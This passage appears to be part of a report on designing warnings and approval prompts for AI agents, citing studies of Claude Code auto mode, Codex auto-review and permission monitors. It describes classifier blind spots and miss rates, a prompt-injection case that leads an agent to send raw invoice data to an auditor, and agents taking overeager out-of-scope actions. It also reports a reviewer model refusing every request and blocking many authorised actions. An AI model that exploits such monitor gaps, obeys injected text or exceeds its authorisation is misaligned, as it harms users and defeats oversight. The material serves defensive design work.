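The formula treats h as fixed, but h falls as people see more prompts. Suppose a product shows a prompt for each of 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At h = 17%, the prompts cost $50,000 and prevent $85,000 of losses, so they look worthwhile. But so many prompts could push h down to 5%, and they would then prevent only $25,000 of losses for the same $50,000. The detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would show only 1,089 prompts, costing about $545, and prevent $22,500 of losses even at h = 5%.

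Each prompt therefore has a hidden cost, because it makes later prompts less effective. If h fell steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt would lower it by 0.24 percentage points. In a session with a 20% chance of another dangerous prompt later, that adds an average cost of $2.40 (0.0024 × $5,000 × 0.2). Including this cost raises the early-session threshold from 0.0006 to about 0.0034. The hidden cost varies by session, but it can easily exceed the visible $0.50.

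OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall (the share of real problems caught) in its automatic code reviewer because users bypass defences that are slow or noisy.

A block needs a different formula. It works whether or not the user pays attention, and it costs the user something only when it is a false alarm. If k is the cost of blocking a harmless action, a block pays when:

p × L > (1 − p) × k, or p > k ÷ (k + L)

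*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how precise a monitor must be for acting on its flags to improve a model's answers. If a mistaken block costs $5 because the agent finds another route within minutes, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of a $5,000 loss is above about 0.1%. That threshold is half the one for a prompt that only 5% of users heed, so a block can make sense where a prompt does not. But if the block ruins an overnight job worth $500, the threshold rises to about 9%.

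### Graded alarms and missing evidence

A product with a single threshold has to treat a doubtful case the same way as an obvious one. Graded alarms match the response to the level of risk. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to sort each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. An adjustable threshold sets the boundary between executing and asking, but lowering it can never turn a refusal into permission.

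In tests, the small model asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have let run, and ran 4.96% of those it should have asked about. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, had corresponding error rates of 8.33% and 27.46%. On an email service that was not in its training data, the small model's error rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7%.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied by service. A higher threshold means more questions, and the best balance between the two errors was at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. These thresholds give both errors equal weight, so a team that also considered the size of the loss would probably set the password manager's threshold even higher.

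Sometimes a detector has too little evidence for any of these grades. The command `git push origin` sends code to a location named `origin`, which might be the project's own repository or somebody else's. Beno labels such cases "unknown" rather than "safe" or "dangerous". Without that label, a product has to guess, and if it wrongly guesses "safe", a user who relies on its warnings will take the lack of one as an all-clear. Shortening long inputs can hide the same lack of evidence. When Beno truncated actions longer than 16 KiB, the share of hazards caught fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models.

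The best response to an "unknown" is often to look for the missing evidence. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. If a forced delete uses a variable whose value is not available to the classifier, Claude Code blocks the command. The agent can then repeat the command with the full path written out so that the classifier can evaluate it.

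Blocking every action that lacks a verdict can also stop many authorised ones. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the model behind Claude Code's classifier with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Opus refused all 197 requests for a detailed judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Unauthorised actions that got through fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but authorised actions blocked by mistake rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

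### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode first checks each action against the user's allow, ask and deny rules, which decide most of the actions they match, although it ignores allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Actions that only read files, and most edits inside the working folder, then go ahead without further review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

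The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same evidence at length and clears most false alarms. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They do not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, or tool output, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate probe scans tool output and adds a warning for the agent when the output looks like an attack.

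Anthropic published these error rates for an earlier version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. If 1 action in 1,000 were overeager, the second stage would raise precision from about 1% to 17%, so about five in six blocks would still be mistakes. It would also increase the number of misses. The miss rate, also 17%, comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

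In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a forced push, which can overwrite the existing commit history.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo shared with Anthropic and a second set it withheld. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

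Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unintended harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. A model graded the harm, and auto mode did better at every level of severity. The comparison leaves out sessions that were never flagged, so it does not give the overall rate of harm in either mode. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would look too low.

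In OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, the first trigger for review is an action that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and approved all but 7. Codex had to stop and ask the user in only three cases. In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it misses any harm an agent does there.

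Vague instructions make these systems much less reliable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test of auto mode, run in April 2026. The test used 128 tasks with clear goals but deliberately vague limits, and compared 253 actions with an answer key. Auto mode let through about four in five of the actions that went too far. Some of these actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed about seven in ten of those it reviewed, and it blocked nearly a third of the permitted actions. These results do not contradict Anthropic's figures, because the test's tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary work.

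Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code wrongly approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex 93% and Qwen Code 80%. Stronger models did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any tool. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but did not say to delete only the user's own.

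When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, misses on the same actions fell to 8–26%, and mistaken blocks fell from 10–42% to 3% or less. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often are not.

A product could ask once, at the start of a job, what it may do, instead of asking repeatedly. It would need to store the answer as a rule. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code shortens a long session, auto mode can lose a limit the user stated in conversation, whereas a deny rule stays in force.

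Even a clear scope does not help if the classifier's input does not show what an action will affect. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues ran the same test on several models and found that, once the scope was clear, giving the classifier such output cut misses from 9% to 2%. Auto mode's classifier does not read tool output because it might contain a prompt injection, so a team that wants this improvement has to give up some of that protection.

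## Wording and placing the warning

Users may look at a warning for only a second or two. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt timed reactions to SSL certificate warnings in Google's Chrome browser, which appear when the browser cannot confirm a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site may just be badly set up. Of the people who continued past the warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds.

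### What the message must contain

A warning should name the hazard, its consequence and what to do instead. In the September deletion, a vague warning might have looked like this:

> **Caution**
> This action may have unintended consequences. Do you want to continue?
> [Yes] [No]

A specific one would be:

> **Warning: this cleanup could delete your original files**
> The test copy contains 614 folders that link to your live project. Clearing them could delete about 48,000 working files and the Git history you would need to restore them.
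> [Skip the linked folders (recommended)] [More options]

The new heading names the hazard because some people will read only the heading. It also avoids the Windows term "reparse point". Everyday words can mislead too. According to Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019), the company dropped "connection" from the heading of Firefox's certificate warning because people in a usability study thought their internet connection was bad.

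The second sentence gives the consequence in terms of things the developer owns. Mozilla similarly replaced a general reference to stolen information with specific mentions of passwords, emails and credit card details. The mention of Git corrects the developer's assumption that any loss would be recoverable.

The warning uses "could" because the program can count the linked files but may be unable to determine whether this command will follow the links. If the program can determine that the command follows them, "will" is better. Firefox's message likewise uses "potential" and "could" because the browser often cannot distinguish an attack from a badly configured site.

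The main button describes what will happen, so the developer does not have to reread the question to work out what "Yes" would mean. "More options" leads to the full command, the list of folders and a way to delete everything anyway. Nothing essential should go under "More options". Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and that nobody in their sample clicked "Technical Details" in Firefox.

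Clear wording does not guarantee understanding, however. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in plain language and cut its reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They then compared it with the text of four existing browser warnings in a survey with 7,537 responses. Asked whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email or give their computer malware, 49.2% of people who saw the new text correctly chose the email, compared with 37.7% of those who saw Chrome's old text. Even the higher figure is no better than guessing between the two answers. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% correctly answered that bank statements were at risk, while 65% thought the hacker could also see things like documents on their computer.

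Felt and colleagues pointed to a conflict in the advice on wording warnings, since a short message in simple words has little room for detail. An AI agent's warning can more easily be both short and specific, because it can name the files at risk, while a certificate warning has to describe a general type of attack.

### Signal words, colours and severity levels

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) ranks the signal words "Danger", "Warning" and "Caution" from highest to lowest risk and pairs them with red, orange and yellow. The ranking is about physical injury, so it does not apply exactly to software, but a product can use the same order if each word always marks the same level of harm. "Warning" suits the deletion message, which leaves "Danger" for more serious harm.

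Strong colours are also best kept for reliable warnings. Chrome's designers kept red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly always right. Certificate warnings have many more false alarms, and if they looked the same, people might start to distrust the malware and phishing warnings. In a field experiment, people heeded 58.3% of grey certificate warnings and 53.3% of otherwise identical yellow ones, although the designers had expected yellow to work well.

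Adding a picture to Chrome's certificate warning made little difference to how often people continued past it. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested images of a policeman, a criminal and a red traffic light in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014). People continued past 66.5% to 68.9% of the warnings with a picture, depending on the image, and 67.9% of those without one.

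Severity levels can also reflect how certain the detector is. In 2024 Chrome began sorting its download warnings into two levels. According to 9to5Google (2024), a grey triangle marks a "suspicious" file, where confidence is lower and the risk is unknown, and a red stop sign marks a "dangerous" one, where confidence and risk are both high. Google (2024) reported that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly, but published no figures. It made the messages more detailed at the same time, so the two levels may not explain all of the improvement.

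A scale like this has no obvious place for an unlikely disaster, such as a small chance that a command will wipe a production database. In such cases, the message has to state the uncertainty and the possible harm separately: "This may be the live database. If it is, the command will erase all customer records."

### Before or after the output

A warning about an action has to come before the action. Chrome's "Not Secure" label can come too late. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) explain in *HTTPS by default* that many unencrypted sites immediately redirect to encrypted ones, so the user never sees the label even though an attacker could have hijacked the first connection. Google therefore planned to have Chrome ask permission by default, from October 2026, before a person's first visit to any unencrypted public site. In a trial, the median user saw less than one of these warnings a week.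 Chrome limits the number by not repeating the warning for sites the person visits regularly.

A chatbot's answer usually causes harm later, when someone acts on it, so a warning can go before, inside or after the text, depending on when the reader needs it. In a plan for a five-day fast, the list of people who should not fast belongs at the top, where readers can see it before they decide to start. The signs that someone should stop are more useful beside the daily instructions. A warning at the end is the easiest to miss, because a reader may copy the plan and leave before reaching it.

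### Making the safe choice easy

Changing the layout of Chrome's certificate warning had a far larger effect than changing its words. In a field experiment reported in 2015, Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of pre-release Chrome to one of four warnings, each shown more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Layout | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
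| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The old layout gave both choices equal prominence. The new one made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind a button marked "Advanced". After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

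The experiment does not separate the effect of the blue button from that of the hidden link. Making people click twice probably deterred few of them by itself. In the 2014 experiment, 98% of people who took the first step past a two-step warning also took the second. Firefox added a further dialog with details of the certificate problem, and about 15% of people turned back there. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision about a warning, and that extra clicks rarely change it. A hidden link may work mainly because it makes clear which choice the browser recommends.

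This kind of layout helps only if the recommendation is usually right. With a poor detector, it would push people into abandoning harmless work. People who cannot find a way to continue may also go somewhere with no protection. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) explains that Chrome lets users continue even past malware warnings because someone determined to see the page could otherwise turn off Chrome's protection altogether or open the page in another browser. A frustrated developer may similarly bypass an agent's permission prompts.

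If possible, the safe choice should also let people finish what they were doing. "Skip the linked folders" clears the rest of the test copy, whereas "Cancel" would leave the developer with the same cleanup to do and a reason to try the dangerous command again.

### Why people continued past browser warnings

The best field evidence on warning design comes from browsers, which can record what people do when a real warning interrupts them. Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in mid-2013. The table gives the click-through rates.

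| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

False alarms explain part of the difference between the rows. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that was almost always right, so nearly everyone who continued took a real risk. Many certificate warnings came from badly configured sites, where continuing was often safe. Akhawe and Felt could not identify these cases, so nobody knows how many of the 70.2% were mistakes.

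Design explains a third to a half of the 37-point gap in click-through rates between Chrome's and Firefox's certificate warnings. In a 2014 experiment, Felt and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, and the click-through rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The users and the browser were otherwise the same, so the design accounts for about 12 points of the gap. The copy left out Firefox's final dialog, which might have reduced the rate by another 8 points.

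Some of the remaining gap comes from what each browser counted. Chrome did not let people continue past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the click-through rate excluded those warnings. If people would always have turned back on those sites, counting those warnings would have narrowed the gap by up to 15 points.

Firefox also remembered when someone had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Suppose a person turns back from one faulty site but visits a second one nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, and Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90%. An "always allow" button in an AI product would distort comparisons in the same way.

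Differences between the two browsers' users probably explain only a few percentage points of the gap, because they should also have affected the malware and phishing warnings, where the gaps were much smaller. However, Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suspected that technically skilled people are more willing to take risks. If so, developers who use coding agents may be more likely than the general public to continue past warnings.

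Chrome's malware warnings also sometimes appeared on sites people trusted. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a malicious source, Chrome covered the whole page with a warning, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Almuhimedi and colleagues analysed 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014 and found that people continued past 25.4% of those on sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those on new sites. In a separate survey, people thought a warning on a well-known site was probably a mistake because such a site was unlikely to contain malware.

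After an agent has finished ten jobs without trouble, users may trust it as they would a familiar website. A warning about the eleventh job should therefore explain what has changed, for example that this test copy contains links to live files.

In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) examined warnings after later redesigns. They surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings the users had just seen. People had many reasons for continuing or turning back, and the reasons varied with the situation. The researchers found no dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that further progress would mean correcting many smaller misunderstandings.

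### Labels and disclaimers in AI products

OpenAI uses the same "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. The explanation beside the label has to identify the hazard, because the name doesn't. Codex's label for internet access comes with a list of permitted websites, so developers can reduce the risk as soon as they read about it. But they may read the label weeks before the agent opens a malicious page.

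OpenAI has promised to remove the label from a feature once better security has reduced the risk enough for general use. This should help the label keep its meaning, because people would learn to ignore it if it stayed on safe features. However, OpenAI's announcement gives no measurable standard for removal, so outsiders cannot check whether the company removes a label too early or too late.

Medical disclaimers have become rare in models' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 patient questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

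The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rates varied widely between companies. The researchers also used the models through APIs, so they would not have seen any notice that a chatbot's app displays around its answers.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low, since their own results for the four 2025 models average about 10%. The average is that high because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type.

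Losing these disclaimers may matter less than it appears, because "I am not a doctor" names no hazard and gives the reader nothing to do. Advice to see a doctor is more useful, but the study did not count it. It is more worrying that, across all the models, disclaimers accompanied 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a specific warning could prevent a dangerous combination. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The browser evidence gives more support to adapting the message than to showing one every time.

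Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, compared three warning formats directly. They had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Each person got one format:

| Format | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| Static disclaimer shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| Small reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| Dialog that interrupted the task when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

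Of the people shown the static disclaimer, 2.7% identified the attack, compared with 17.2% of those shown the interruptive dialog. The dialog also appeared at the moment of danger, so its advantage may come from timing as well as from the interruption. The difference between the reminder and the dialog could easily be chance, because the results tables list only 60 people for each, although the paper's group sizes are inconsistent.

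The dialog helped most when people could check the problem quickly. In a web search task, 50% of people with the dialog noticed something wrong, compared with 9.8% of those with the static disclaimer. In a travel-booking task, where the agent had inflated a price to favour one company, the figures were 15% and 7.9%. Only about 20 people per task saw the dialog, but the results are consistent with the argument for specific messages. A traveller who sees the original fare beside the agent's price can spot the problem without searching the whole itinerary, as they would have to after seeing only "suspicious output".

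## Asking for confirmation before an agent acts

A confirmation step lets the user decide whether an action goes ahead, but only if the agent asks about the right actions and the user can tell from the screen what will happen. The designer has to decide which actions need approval, what each approval covers and how long it lasts, what the screen shows, and what the agent does if the user refuses or does not answer.

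### Which actions need approval

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five kinds of action that need an explicit oversight policy: transferring money, deleting things, handling credentials such as passwords, changing permissions, and sending messages to outsiders. A product has to ask before making a payment or sending an email, because these take effect elsewhere at once, but it can hold back a file deletion and let the user decide later.

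*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area and shows the user the net result at the end, to accept or discard. It prompts the user before sensitive access, such as reading a login key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without it (99%), with fewer interruptions for the user. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the damage stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject it.

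In the September deletion, a similar system would have left the developer's originals intact and listed about 48,000 missing files for review. The final review still depends on somebody reading that list, and staging cannot undo an email that has been sent.

Coding agents draw the line in different places. Zhong and colleagues recorded these default rules for the agents' built-in file tools:

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
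|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse changes |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse |

Shell commands go through separate filters and sandboxes. The Claude Code row describes manual approval, but since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid personal and team plans have started in auto mode.

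Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended either to ask constantly or to give the user little control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action that a permission covered and did not let users approve any of them in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on, but only for all tools at once.

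Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. In a test with "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. A draft does little harm, but someone who has chosen "Needs approval" will assume that the chatbot has not acted if no prompt appears. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so the test covered an older design.

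### Approving a step or a whole plan

Asking about each step lets the user judge a specific action, but a long task can produce dozens of requests. Many coding agents can instead present a plan for approval before they start.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but the rates don't establish it, because they also depend on how much there is to reject. Most single requests are for routine commands that even a careful reader would approve. A plan contains many choices about design and scope, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a revision. A developer who rejects a plan because they prefer a different library may not have noticed a step that deletes a database. To compare the quality of review, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous action in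 plans and in single requests and count how many people caught it in each.

Rejection rates also differ between products. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployment of HULA, another coding system, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners, whose accounts suggest that people often review plans superficially. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans without scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the code afterwards. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Focusing on the code is sensible when the plan produces nothing else, but checking afterwards is too late if carrying out the plan destroys something. Another practitioner blamed repeated confirmations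 for a habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" without any discussion of the plan.

Even careful reading can miss problems in a plan. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow. The restriction appeared only in another team's wiki, so reading the plan would not have revealed it. Waypoint, the tool that Felder and colleagues built, therefore makes the agent list its assumptions and lets the developer challenge each one. In a comparison with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers using Waypoint gave more feedback on what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control and spent longer on the review. These results show more engagement, but they don't establish that developers caught more dangerous steps.

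Plans may help mainly by changing what the agent does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four kinds of oversight. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based kinds, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible. Agents also depart from plans. Even after a user approves a plan, a product should still ask before the agent takes a step that goes beyond it or cannot be undone.

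Checkpoints during a task can also save time, because the user can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. In the 48-person experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But users differ in how much checking they want. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Interviewees in the same study tended to supervise the agent less as they grew more confident in it.

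### How long an approval lasts

An approval can cover one action, a session or every future use of a tool. The broadest kind, usually labelled "Always allow", can authorise much more than the user intended. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) describe a salesperson whose agent asks to search for pricing data. The salesperson clicks "Always allow" for the search tool while the agent is working in a sales folder, and the same permission later lets the agent search the salesperson's entire home directory. A similar approval for the email tool, given so that the agent could send a brochure, lets it send any file to anyone.

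The researchers built a program called ConLeash that offers permissions broader than "once" but narrower than "always". For the search, the user can allow the current file or everything in the sales folder. For the email, the options limit both the attachment and the recipient. ConLeash saves the choice, allows later actions within that limit, and asks again when the agent tries to go beyond it.

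Sixteen people tried ConLeash and a conventional permission screen with the options "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow". They granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional screen. Every lasting permission in ConLeash had a limit, while those granted on the conventional screen had none. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no prompt because the user's earlier choices covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

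Before the experiment, 13 of the participants said they used "Always allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Some of them may have chosen ConLeash's lasting permissions just to avoid more prompts. Even so, a limited permission granted in haste exposes less than an unlimited one. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own product, so the results are better evidence that people will use limited, lasting permissions than that they will choose the right limits.

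ConLeash also performed well on recordings of 50 real work sessions from six developers. The researchers counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, while a conventional "Always allow" would have let them all through. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six, because it judges whether an action is risky in itself and does not track the scope of earlier approvals. In one session, it allowed an agent with permission to work in one project to delete a folder in another, treating the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. Many of the 291 actions may have been harmless, so the count does not measure damage. ConLeash also relies on a language model to classify each action, which takes 4.69 seconds unless the result is already stored.

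People also need a way to revoke permissions. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not revoke an agent's access to a folder from within the app. A new session started without the access, but reopening an old session restored it. Wang and colleagues found no production system that both widened and narrowed permissions in a principled way as the work changed, so repeated approvals tend to accumulate. It is safer for permissions to expire by default when the task ends, and for the product to show a list of active permissions with a button to revoke each one.

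### What the approval screen should show

Many approval screens show the command and leave the user to work out its effect. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and 31 involved an approval request that did not give the user enough information. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code is in the file. In another example, Codex showed a long shell script that edited one file, and it offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, which can edit any file.

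Even a clear description of the next action can hide the danger if the harm comes from the whole sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile a batch of supplier invoices and email an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent has permission to send email, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file would break the user's rule only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

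A full log of the agent's work contains the necessary evidence, but the user has to find the relevant entries and connect them. Hossain and colleagues designed a confirmation screen that does this for the user. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Text directly above the buttons explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the log entries behind this explanation. The screen does not indicate whether the action breaks the restriction, so the user still has to judge that.

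In November 2026, the researchers reported an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on requests like this one. Each person used one of four screens and saw six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
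| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the summary itself is uncertain, since the last two screens contained the same facts. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary made no difference when a violation depended on several earlier steps, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain them. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each screen.

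Better screens also made people refuse more legitimate work. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most users would meet. If only 1 request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the summary screen would prevent about three more unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests than the short description, but cause about 58 more mistaken refusals. Leaving aside the extra reading time, the summary would be worthwhile if an unsafe approval did at least 19 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That is likely when the unsafe action leaks customer records, but unlikely when it misfiles a note. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also read less carefully than these volunteers.

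A summary can make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display for checking an agent's finished work. It listed the task's requirements, put a green tick beside those the agent had met, and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve people used both this display and an ordinary log to judge whether an agent's answers were correct.

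When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the log. With so few people, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The ticks are a plausible cause, because the display showed one whenever the agent concluded that it had met a requirement, even if it was wrong.

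The facts on an approval screen should therefore come from the program's record of what happened, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' design. Even then, the program can overlook something. Their monitor, which traces where each file's contents came from, detected 89.2% of 120 test violations, missed seven and labelled six "unknown". The screen should show an "unknown" result as a gap in the evidence.

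The same monitor was more effective when it blocked actions itself. The researchers tested two small open-weight models as agents in a total of 240 attack runs. The agents carried out an unsafe action in 110 runs when the program approved everything, and in 13 when it blocked every action that the monitor had flagged or could not assess. With blocking, they completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. A product could let the monitor block clear violations and ask the user only about uncertain cases, explaining what evidence is missing.

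### How reliably agents ask

In many products, the model itself decides when to ask for confirmation. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI reported that the model had asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. Two versions of Operator, an earlier agent, had scored 90.8% and 92.1%. ChatGPT agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

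OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from how the test scored the results. These figures measure only recall, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. A product team therefore also needs to measure how often the agent asks unnecessarily.

More recent tests instead measure how often agents do things they have no authority to do. In OpenAI's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model made fewer unauthorised transactions when it had a policy on when to ask. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill.

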